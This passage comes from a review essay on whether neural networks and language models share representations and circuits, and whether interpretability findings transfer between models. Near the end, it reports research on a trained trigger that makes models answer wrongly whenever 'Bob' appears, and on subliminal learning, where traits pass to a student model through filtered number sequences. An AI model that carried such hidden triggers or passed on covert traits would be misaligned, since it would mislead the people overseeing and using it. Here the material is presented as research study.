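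The choice of score also matters, since linear regression, RSA and CKA ranked a collection of models somewhat differently in a 2024 comparison that Yamins and Nayebi cite. The correlations between the scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Yamins and Nayebi think duplicated features or uneven sampling of neurons in experiments could cause this disagreement. Duplicated features are a real difference between systems, while uneven sampling is a flaw in the data.

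Thobani and colleagues avoid some of this by using the kind of map that relates one animal's neurons to another's. They also predict the model's activity from the brain's, which can reveal activity in the model that no brain has.

### When is a task hard enough?

Some findings are stronger evidence for or against the contravariance principle than others. A result that the principle predicted before the experiment is better evidence than an observation it was meant to explain.

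| Finding | Relation to the principle |
|---|---|
| Harder tasks make recurrent dynamics more alike | Predicted before the experiment |
| More accurate classifiers predict IT better, up to a point | Known beforehand, and part of what the principle was meant to explain |
| Wider networks are more alike | Contrary to the advice on network size |
| Static representations do not follow difficulty | Not predicted |
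| The most accurate classifiers predict IT less well | Compatible only if labelling photographs is the wrong task |
| Networks learn path integration without grid cells | Compatible only if path integration is not hard enough, or omits something the brain must do |

When networks solve a task in different ways, saying that the task was not hard enough explains nothing if the only sign of a hard task is that networks converge on it. For example, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units each to switch between four frequency bands on command. Some switches activated a different group of units. In others, the average activity shifted to a level at which the network oscillates at a different speed, or the units changed their timing so that certain frequencies cancelled out. The mechanism for a given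 switch varied from run to run. The only one that appeared in every run was the separate group of units for the slowest rhythm.

Switching between four rhythms is harder than producing one, but the training goal depended only on the frequencies in the units' average activity, so individual units could do almost anything. A defender of the contravariance principle could reasonably call the task easy for that reason. That judgment would be more convincing if it were based on a measurement of the task's difficulty made before anyone compared the networks.

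Yamins and Nayebi call for standard scales of task difficulty and suggest starting with the minimum number of units a layer must use nonlinearly to reach a given error. Researchers could estimate this by retraining a network with ever narrower layers until it can no longer reach that error. The estimate can be too high, because a narrower network may be capable of the task even if training doesn't find the right weights. It also depends on the architecture, and researchers can't use this method on monkeys because they can't retrain one with a narrower visual cortex.

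Huang and colleagues mention a related measure, the smallest number of directions in weight space to which training can be restricted and still find a solution. They also measured how many past time steps a predictor needs to get the next output right. It needed 25 for delayed discrimination, two for sine waves, and one for the flip-flop and path integration. By that measure, a 32-bit flip-flop should be no harder than a 3-bit one, since each channel needs only its latest input and its previous output. But adding channels clearly affected the dynamics, so memory alone doesn't adequately measure difficulty.

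A convincing test would rank several unrelated tasks by one of these measures before comparing any networks. Researchers would then train networks of several widths on each task, hold feature learning fixed, and compare the activity that doesn't drive the output. They would also search for alternative solutions that ordinary training misses. The principle predicts that solutions will vary less on tasks with higher scores, even when the tasks are as different as remembering a number and recognising a face. If tasks with high scores kept producing very different solutions, defenders of the principle could no longer reply that the tasks were too easy.

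## At what level do language models share circuits?

Two language models may differ only in their random seed, or also in their size, training text and design. We can expect models that differ in more ways to share no more than models that differ only in seed.

### Attention heads across seeds

Most published explanations of language models assign roles to attention heads. To find out whether heads recur, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained GPT-style transformers in 26 combinations of design and training method. They used 50 seeds for each combination with two, four or eight layers, and five seeds for each with twelve. They compared heads by their attention patterns, the tables of how strongly each token in a prompt attends to itself and to every earlier token:

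1. Run 100 prompts through two models and record every head's attention pattern.
2. For each head in the first model, find the head in the same layer of the second whose patterns are most similar on average.
3. Repeat this with every other seed and average the best scores.

A score of 1 means the head has an exact counterpart in every other model. In one eight-layer design, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and their scores dipped more in deeper models. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly.

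The score depends on prompt length, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads recur. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, and for the second token, the previous token is the first. The two heads' attention patterns therefore match on two tokens, and their similarity on a prompt of n tokens is 2/n. That is 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty, although neither head's rule has changed. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but some of the drop probably comes from the score itself.

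The dip in stability in the middle layers is similarly hard to interpret. Heads in the first and last layers are more similar to one another within a layer than heads in the middle layers are. A head with many near-duplicates is easy to match in another model, so high stability may partly reflect a lack of specialisation. Correcting each head's stability score by subtracting its similarity to a typical head in the other model would give a fairer comparison.

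Heads in the eight- and twelve-layer models were considerably more stable when the models were trained with AdamW, a version of the common training method Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at each step. The models predicted text almost equally well with either method. The researchers tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The task was the same with both methods, so its difficulty can't explain the extra agreement.

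Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream, where the components' outputs are summed, is more stable than the heads. This could be because different heads produce the same combined result. But they measured the residual stream with CKA, which can be high even for unrelated wide layers, so its scores are not directly comparable with those for the heads.

### One family of models against another

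Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of several sizes use much the same algorithm to complete the sentence about Mary and John. Results have been less consistent across models from different families.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, from 160 million to about 7 billion parameters. In Pythia, every attention head has its own weights. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share the weights that determine how a head recognises a relevant token and what it copies from that token. On the Mary-and-John sentences, disabling a single head was enough to remove more than 80% of the preference for the right name in each Qwen model, whereas the Pythia models required disabling two to five. On random repeated sequences, the Qwen models required disabling two to six heads, and the two larger Pythia models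 required 22 and 28. Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is.

Part of this contrast comes from what counts as one head. In the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, six heads share each shared set of weights, so disabling one set affects all six. Also, in the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Disabling it may damage the model's processing of any input, in which case the head is not specific to either task. The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Isolating the effect of attention design would require models that differ only in that design.

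In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. Pythia and OLMo are conventional transformers, while OLMoE uses only some of its 7 billion parameters for each token. For each task, Xu selected groups of heads by where they attend, disabled each group and measured the change in how often the model's top prediction was right. The table gives the changes on the Mary-and-John task, in percentage points.

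| Heads disabled | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Attend to the right answer | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |

The most important group is different in each model. Xu repeated the analysis for three more tasks: choosing a later year, continuing an ordered list, and recalling which city a person lives in. No two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same leading group with a similar effect. Xu concludes that models can differ even in the type of attention pattern that carries the signal, and recommends working out each model's circuit from scratch.

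The table also shows more agreement between the models than this conclusion suggests. Disabling the heads that attend to the repeated name reduced performance by almost the same amount in Pythia and OLMo. It did not change OLMoE's accuracy, but it cut the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore seem to matter in all three models, although they are the most important group only in OLMo.

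OLMoE's accuracy is also hard to interpret. It scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but its top prediction was right on only 58.6%, because it often predicted a function word or punctuation mark instead. Disabling the previous-token heads may have raised accuracy by making the model more likely to output a name, without changing which name it scored higher.

Xu had only one training run of each model, so some of the differences between families could be due to the seed rather than the family.

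A head's attention pattern may not show how it affects the output. In the task about cities, Xu selected the five Pythia heads that attended most to the city in question, and disabling them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. But four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, and Xu suggests that this interfered with the task. Bali and colleagues also matched heads by attention pattern alone, so a head they call stable may not have the same effect on the output in every model.

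Wang and colleagues found that a transformer and Mamba, which have even less in common, use similar circuits for simple copying. So how much two models share depends on the behaviour as well as on how different the models are.

### Does input processing transfer better than reasoning?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, propose that language models understand a question in similar ways but reach the answer in different ways. They studied 14 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with two larger ones as a check, and recorded the models' activity at the end of each of 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

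For each model, they found the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 in the layers before this point and 0.274 in the later ones. They infer that findings about circuits that process the input, such as induction heads, should hold across architectures, but findings about reasoning circuits in late layers are unlikely to.

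The first half of that inference is weak because a CKA of 0.875 may not be high. In the same study, untrained models averaged 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. The earlier estimate of CKA's chance level, d/(n − 1 + d), gives about 0.79 for two unrelated layers of 3,000 independent units compared on 800 questions. The chance level would be lower if the units were correlated, but without calibration the pre-decision score is little evidence of shared processing.

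The second half depends on a low score that does not fit well with the CKA of 0.917 that Usama and Chang report for deep layers elsewhere in the study. The two figures may cover different sets of layers, in which case the scores depend heavily on where the boundary falls. The signal that sets the boundary also seems weak. A classifier trained on one model was right 66% of the time on another, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time.

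Late layers might differ for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Models with different vocabularies have to prepare different output tokens, and one model may begin its answer with a letter where another begins with "The". The researchers did not test whether any circuit transferred. Induction heads are not clearly on either side of the boundary, since they search the input and also raise the score of the next word. In models of one design trained from different random seeds, Bali and colleagues found the middle layers less stable than the last ones, which a simple division into shared early layers and unshared late layers would not predict.

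The same study found that models were more alike on questions that few of them answered correctly (CKA 0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). The contravariance principle doesn't cover models that fail a task, so this result doesn't contradict it. In mathematics, though, models were less alike on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic can be done correctly in only a few ways, so the models that succeed have to resemble each other. This is close to Cao and Yamins' reasoning, but Usama and Chang proposed it after seeing the results and say that it needs independent testing.

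### Different circuits within one model

Comparing "the circuit" for a task in two models assumes each model has a single circuit for it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption in GPT-2 Small, a Qwen model and a Llama model. They wrote variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter but not what the model had to do. For each variant, they found a circuit made up of 5% of the model's connections and measured its faithfulness on the other variants.

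A circuit failed to transfer if it was less faithful on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than the estimated noise. The table shows how many pairs of variants had each outcome, across all three models.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
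| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. A one-way failure is harder to interpret, because one variant's circuit may include all the components required for the other, plus some extra. Some failures were large, such as in Qwen, where a circuit for recalling the first of several objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth.

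When Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, they found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The separate addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the separate box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections came from these two circuits. So a highly faithful circuit may combine several mechanisms, and the usual faithfulness check would not reveal it. Two models could then appear to have different circuits because researchers used different mixtures of prompts.

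Makou and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their structurally different circuits in Pythia generally worked on each other's prompts. But they studied how models copy repeated sequences, the one task on which all of Rai and colleagues' circuits also transferred. They varied only how common the words were, a much smaller change than moving from the first object to the eighth. A smaller test on matching verbs to their subjects gave a similar result. Both studies can be right if copying uses one mechanism and some other tasks use several.

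Makou and colleagues identified another way to overestimate how well a circuit works. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, even if the discovery method selected only a few. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Two models' circuits may therefore both pass the test because of connections that neither circuit includes.

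A circuit may also contain components that the model uses for nearly everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models, keeping the attention heads and MLP blocks that were important on at least half of a task's examples. With the discovery method EAP-IG, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits for other tasks did. With another method, RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

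This happened because the circuits overlapped heavily. The overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their components. The two methods' circuits for the *same* task had an overlap of only 0.23, or about 37% by the same conversion. Two random selections of a tenth of the components would have an overlap of about 0.05, so the methods agree more than chance would predict, but changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

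Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred on at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. Thus, no level had circuits that were both consistent within a task and specific to it.

These results provide two baselines for comparing two models' circuits for the same task. The circuits should count as similar only if they overlap more than circuits for different tasks do, and as different only if they differ more than the circuits found by repeatedly analyzing one model with the same method.

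### Five ways for two components to correspond

Researchers also need to say what kind of match they are looking for. Trott proposes five axes along which two components, such as attention heads in different models, can correspond.

| Axis | What the two components have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | They perform the same function |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
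| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other components in similar ways |
| Configurational | They occupy similar regions of weight space or activity space |

Under this scheme, only a shared function is necessary for two circuits to count as the same. The other axes provide additional information. Induction heads are similar across models on most of them, including position, since they tend to occur at similar relative depths.

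Trott tested two of the axes on heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. At 16 points in training, Trott ran ten English stories through each model and measured how much of its attention each head gave to the preceding token. In all four sizes, the highest value among the heads rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. These curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models, the rise came slightly earlier, was steeper, and reached a higher peak.

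The heads' locations varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token head was usually in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads' appearance is systematic but their location is not.

The contrast between timing and layer may be smaller than it looks, because the study compared them by different standards. Any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will have a high correlation, and the overall fit placed the rise anywhere between 512 and 2,000 steps. Timing could therefore vary fourfold and still count as agreement, while a move to the next layer counted as a difference. The study also measured only where heads attend and, as Trott notes, did not establish that these heads affect the models' predictions in the same way.

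### Testing for a shared explanation without stating it

The functional axis requires someone to describe the function first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models have the same explanation without knowing what it is. They call an explanation at a chosen level of detail an interpretation, and any network it correctly describes an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. Méloux and colleagues found that one circuit can have many valid descriptions. The definition avoids this problem because it compares whole sets of networks.

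Nobody can list every implementation, so the algorithm, called Congruity, uses samples:

1. Create variants of models A and B by altering components outside the circuit for the task. These changes should leave the interpretation intact.
2. Compare one variant of A with another variant of A and with a variant of B. Measure the distance between representations by how badly a linear map predicts each from the other.
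3. Record whether the two variants of A are at least as close to each other as A is to B. Do the same starting from B, and repeat.

If A and B have the same interpretation, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time. Let q be the share of comparisons in which the own variant is closer. The final score is 1 − |2q − 1|, so it is 1 when q is 50%, 0.2 when q is 90%, and 0 when q is 100%.

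Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. With 100 variants of each algorithm, the score was high between networks that used the same one. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it seems to reflect degrees of similarity.

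They then applied it to the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 and Pythia. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits earlier findings that the families use somewhat different circuits. It also suggests that an explanation of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model could hold for the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

The theory gives limits on how different two interpretations can be. Let D be the distance between them, defined as the furthest that any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other. Let r be the measured distance between the two models' representations. Under the theory's assumptions,

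(r − e)/(L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + e + 2ω

Here e covers differences between the models' outputs and the error in relating each layer linearly to the output. L limits how much a small change in a circuit can affect the representation, and ω is the error from judging circuits by their representations. Each κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation.

Suppose r is 0.2, L is 1, and both errors are zero. Then D lies between 0.1 and 0.4 if each κ is 0.1, but between 0.1 and 10.2 if each κ is 5. A very abstract interpretation has widely varying implementations and therefore a large κ, so similar representations are weak evidence that two such interpretations are equivalent. A third result is that the algorithm should detect a difference between interpretations unless implementations of one vary too much or an implementation of the other happens to have a similar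 representation.

The method has two practical limitations. First, it requires a known circuit, because step 1 alters only components outside it. Sun and Toneva took the circuits for GPT-2 and Pythia from earlier studies. Second, the variants are all made by altering one trained network, so they keep its weights inside the circuit. A separately trained network could have the same algorithm and still be further away than any variant, so a low score between GPT-2 and Pythia could come from differences in training. Scores between networks of one design trained from different seeds would show how much difference to expect when the algorithm is probably the same.

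### Where the evidence is strongest, and how to settle the rest

The best evidence that language models share circuits is for the function of components that copy from earlier text. These components appear in models with different seeds, sizes and architectures, and circuits for copying transfer between sets of prompts. There is much less evidence that the head with a given function is in the same place in each model. Whether models share an algorithm for a task with several steps, such as the one about Mary and John, is contested. The algorithm looks stable within Pythia and GPT-2, but model families differ in training data and seed as well as attention design, so comparisons between them can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

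An experiment could separate these factors by training models on the same text with the same tokenizer, half with ordinary attention and half with grouped-query attention, using several seeds for each. A second set of models would be trained on different text. Researchers would apply one discovery method several times to each model, using the same variants of the task. Before examining the new models, they would write down the steps of the proposed algorithm and predict how each model's answers will change when they alter the information passed between steps.

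If two seeds of one design differed as much as two families do, the differences Xu found would not be evidence about families. If seeds agreed but attention designs did not, we could expect an explanation to hold only within a design. If the predicted changes occurred in every model but came from different heads, the models would share the algorithm but not the components.

The same experiment could test Usama and Chang's claim. Researchers would note which steps finish before the answer can be read from the model's activity, then check whether predictions about those steps hold in more models than predictions about later steps. The seeds Trott used are public, so researchers could start comparing seeds without training new models, at least for tasks that a 410-million-parameter model can do.

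## Can an explanation be carried from one model to another and used there?

To test whether a finding transfers, researchers can take something learned in model A, apply it in model B and measure whether it works. They may carry over a method, a hypothesis or a finished explanation. A method such as activation patching transfers if it gives useful results in model B, even when those results differ from the ones in model A. A hypothesis such as "Model B probably has induction heads in its middle layers" saves work if such guesses are right often enough. A finished explanation needs much better evidence, because people would rely on it in model B without checking it again.

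### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one

Shao and colleagues tested this directly for circuits. Their method, Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment, predicts which attention heads and MLP blocks in a large model matter for a task from the ones that matter in a small model:

1. Score each component of the small model by its importance for the task, using a fast approximation of activation patching. Llama-3 1B has 528 components.
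2. Multiply the list of scores by a matrix W to get a score for each component of the large model. Llama-3 3B has 700.
3. Squeeze each of these scores into a number m between 0 and 1. Together the numbers form a soft mask, which can keep a component partly.
4. Run the large model on a corrupted prompt, but set each component's activity to m × (its activity on the clean prompt) + (1 − m) × (its activity on the corrupted prompt).
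5. Adjust W to reduce the loss, and repeat with other prompts and tasks.

The loss is

loss = D(P_clean ‖ P_mixed) + λ × (average of m)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the mixed run gives the same output probabilities as the clean run, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Without that term, W could set every m to 1 and keep the whole model.

To test W on a new task, Shao and colleagues trained it on five tasks and applied it to the small model's scores for a sixth. They then measured the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. If faithfulness stays at 0 until the circuit includes half the components, then rises steadily to 1, the area is 0.25. An untrained W scored 0.25 on every task, so a score of 0.25 is effectively zero. The table compares the transferred circuits in Llama-3 3B with circuits from direct attribution, which scores the 3B model's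 own components.

| Task | Transferred from 1B | Direct attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Simple multiple choice | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Addition | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Subtraction | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easier set | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Science questions, harder set | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The transferred circuits have the higher average only because of arithmetic, where direct attribution found almost nothing. On the other four tasks, direct attribution averages 0.44 and transfer 0.41. Most of the "new" tasks also closely resembled a task in the training set. For example, W was trained on subtraction before it was tested on addition. The Mary-and-John task didn't resemble any training task, and the transferred circuit scored only 0.31 on it.

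Shuffling the small model's scores before applying W lowered the average from 0.44 to 0.30, so the result depends on which of the small model's components are important. The task they are important for may matter less. Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks overlap heavily, so W could have learned to pick out a general-purpose set of components in the large model, and shuffling would lower the average in that case too. Applying W to the small model's scores for a different task would show how much of the result is task-specific.

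Results for other pairs of models were weaker compared with direct attribution:

| Small and large model | Transferred | Direct attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.31 | 0.87 |

Circuits from the 1B Llama model scored about the same in the 8B model as in the 3B model, although Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the difference in size grows. In the 8B model, the 1B circuits also scored higher than circuits from the 3B model. Direct attribution, by contrast, worked much better on the 8B model than on the 3B model, which also counts against their suggestion that transferred circuits sometimes score higher because attribution is less reliable in larger models. In Qwen2.5, transfer barely beat an untrained W even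 between models of similar size, so model family seems to matter more than the difference in size.

Transfer failed even more clearly in GPT-2. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Medium, direct attribution scored 1.42, while the circuit transferred from GPT-2 Small scored 0.22, even though W was trained on that task.

A more flexible map doesn't solve the problem. When Shao and colleagues replaced W with a small neural network, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on training tasks but fell from 0.44 to 0.32 on new ones.

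Training W also requires full access to the large model, because it involves intervening on that model's activity. The method saves computation only if researchers reuse W for many tasks. Even then, it gives them a hypothesis about where the circuit is but doesn't show what its components do.

### Moving directions between models

Researchers can push a model towards some behaviour, such as answering in French, by adding a direction called a steering vector to a layer's activity. They usually compute the vector as the difference between the layer's average activity on two sets of prompts. To use it in another model, they need a map from the first model's activity to the second's. A linear map is enough if the two layers are linearly aligned.

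Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted such a map from Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B. They trained it on the two models' activity for ten million tokens of general text, without steering vectors. They then used the map to transfer steering vectors for 13 multiple-choice tasks about attitudes, such as openness to experience. For each task, they compared the 9B model's preferences when steered with the transferred vector to its preferences when steered with its own. The average correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

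These correlations do not measure how much of the steering effect survived. The same model answers the same questions in both cases, so two vectors that did nothing would give a correlation of 1. A comparison with random vectors would help. The generated text is more direct evidence that something transferred. The 9B model had previously continued a passage by writing about a new religion, but with a vector for dogs from the 2B model, it wrote about a dog-catcher and fleas.

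There is also an oddity in the method. A steering vector is a difference between two patterns of activity, so the map's constant term should cancel:

(Tz₁ + c) − (Tz₂ + c) = T(z₁ − z₂)

Bello and colleagues nevertheless add the constant to each transferred vector, which gives all of them the same extra component.

Researchers disagree about whether a linear map is enough. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), by Oozeer and colleagues, also moved steering vectors, but mainly with a nonlinear map. According to Bello and colleagues, linear maps gave mixed or negative results in that study. Oozeer and colleagues trained their map on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors. This is an easier test than using a map trained on general text, because the training data already contains the contrast the map must preserve.

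### Stitching two models together

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained two linear maps together between two language models, one in each direction, on 180,000 samples of web text. Each map had to predict one model's activity from the other's, and applying both maps in turn had to return roughly the original activity. They tested the maps by running the early layers of one model, mapping the result and feeding it into the later layers of the other.

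The combined network had a prediction error of 3.08 when going from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium, about the same as Small alone (3.07) and worse than Medium alone (2.77). From Gemma-2 2B to 9B, the error was 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

Chen and colleagues then transferred whole sparse autoencoders. They mapped the large model's activity down to the small model, applied the small model's autoencoder and mapped the result back up. Since the maps are linear, these steps combine into a single autoencoder for the large model. It described the large model poorly. The share of unexplained variance rose from 11% to 39% in GPT-2 and from 21% to 42% in Gemma, partly because a transferred autoencoder can use only as many dimensions as the small model has. For Gemma, that is 2,304 of the large model's 3,584.

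In Pythia, though, an autoencoder that started from the transferred one reached high accuracy with 30% to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch. The small model's features were useful guesses about the large model's, but they needed correction.

The experiments on steering vectors for languages give the best measurements of how much survives transfer between models. Chen and colleagues steered Gemma-2 9B on 163 prompts that did not specify a language and counted the answers in the target language.

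| Target language | With the 9B model's own vector | With the vector from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

The Greek vector worked 85% of the time in the 2B model, and the 9B model could be steered into Greek with its own vector, so the failure comes from the map between the two models. Languages that were more common in the web text used to train the maps generally transferred better. If the map fails because it was trained on too little Greek, training it on more Greek text should fix it. If that doesn't work, the two models may represent Greek in ways that a single linear map can't match while also matching everything else.

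French has the opposite problem. The 9B model's own vector failed, so a ratio of transferred to direct performance would exaggerate how well the transfer worked. Direct attribution was a similarly weak baseline on arithmetic.

Vectors for instructions about an answer's format transferred less well than those for languages. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed the format vectors from prompts with special markers for chat turns, which the web text did not contain. Researchers therefore can't assume that a map trained on ordinary text will work on a behaviour that appears mainly in conversation.

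### Probes can transfer without explaining anything

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a layer's activity. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and applied them to activity mapped from the 160-million-parameter model. Averaged over eight datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model.

But a model may not use the information a probe reads. Usama and Chang tested this with their probe, which predicts whether a model will answer correctly. When they removed the directions the probe relied on from a model's activity, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed, depending on the test. Since the probe had barely beaten a simple baseline on other models, it may have missed the directions that matter. Either way, its transfer is weak evidence of how any of the models reach their answers. A transferred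 steering vector is better evidence, because it changes what the second model does.

### Using transformer tools on recurrent models

By 2024, recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV could match transformers of the same size, but it was unclear whether interpretability tools made for transformers would work on them. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three of these tools on recurrent models.

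Steering worked in a Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters, but its effects were somewhat smaller than in a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in the Mamba model and 0.2 in the transformer. For some behaviours, such as flattering the user, steering had almost no effect in either model.

Another tool, the tuned lens, translates the activity in each layer into a prediction of the next token. In the recurrent models, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth.

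For the third test, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted probes on easy questions without "Bob" and applied them to hard questions that included it. The best simple probe separated true answers from false ones with a score of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These results show that the methods transfer. Paulo and colleagues fitted every vector, lens and probe afresh on each model, so the methods' success does not imply that Mamba and a transformer use the same mechanism. They also left out circuit methods, which depend more on a model's particular components.

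Later work filled part of that gap, starting with Wang and colleagues' study of the induction circuit in Mamba. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapted a method that blocks attention between chosen positions in a text, and found both similarities and differences in how transformers and Mamba move factual information. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that many techniques do not directly apply to recurrent models. How these models store information in their state, and how to trace cause and effect from one update to the next, are among the open questions it lists.

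### Subliminal learning and what is specific to one model

Some of the information in a model's activity is specific to that model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an example they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name owls when asked about its favourite animal. This happened mainly when teacher and student began as copies of the same model.

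A simplified calculation shows why shared starting weights would help. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change δ. Their outputs then differ by about Jδ, where J records how much each output responds to each weight. Training the student to close that gap changes its weights in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap of this direction with the teacher's own change is

δ · JᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖²

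which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away, whatever the training data are about. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its outputs respond to its weights differently and there is no such guarantee.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model to love an animal shifts its activity in roughly one direction. That shift also changes which numbers the model tends to write, and a student trained on those numbers learns a similar shift. When they replaced the student's activity along this direction with the original model's, the student lost more than half of its preference for the animal.

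They then tested whether the link between traits and numbers is the same in Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3. Steering a model towards a trait with its own vector made it better at predicting numbers that the same model had generated with that trait. But steering OLMo this way made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. The two models can each have a direction for liking cats and still connect it to different numbers, so an explanation of why certain numbers give Qwen this trait would probably be false of OLMo. A steering vector moved between models could also have the intended effect but different side effects, which a test of the intended effect alone would miss.

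Skills may behave in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on answers that a more skilled copy of it gave to unrelated instructions. A Nemotron student trained the same way scored 9.5%, and its control scored 9.3%.

Shared starting weights are not strictly necessary, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia models that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted the students that were more likely than every control student to name the target animal.

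| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The medians exclude every student that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect. In OLMo models, sharing the random starting weights made no consistent difference, but transfer was again strongest when teacher and student were the same trained model. Some preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo. Differences between models therefore weaken transfer without always preventing it, and how much they weaken it depends on the whole history of training as well as the random seed.

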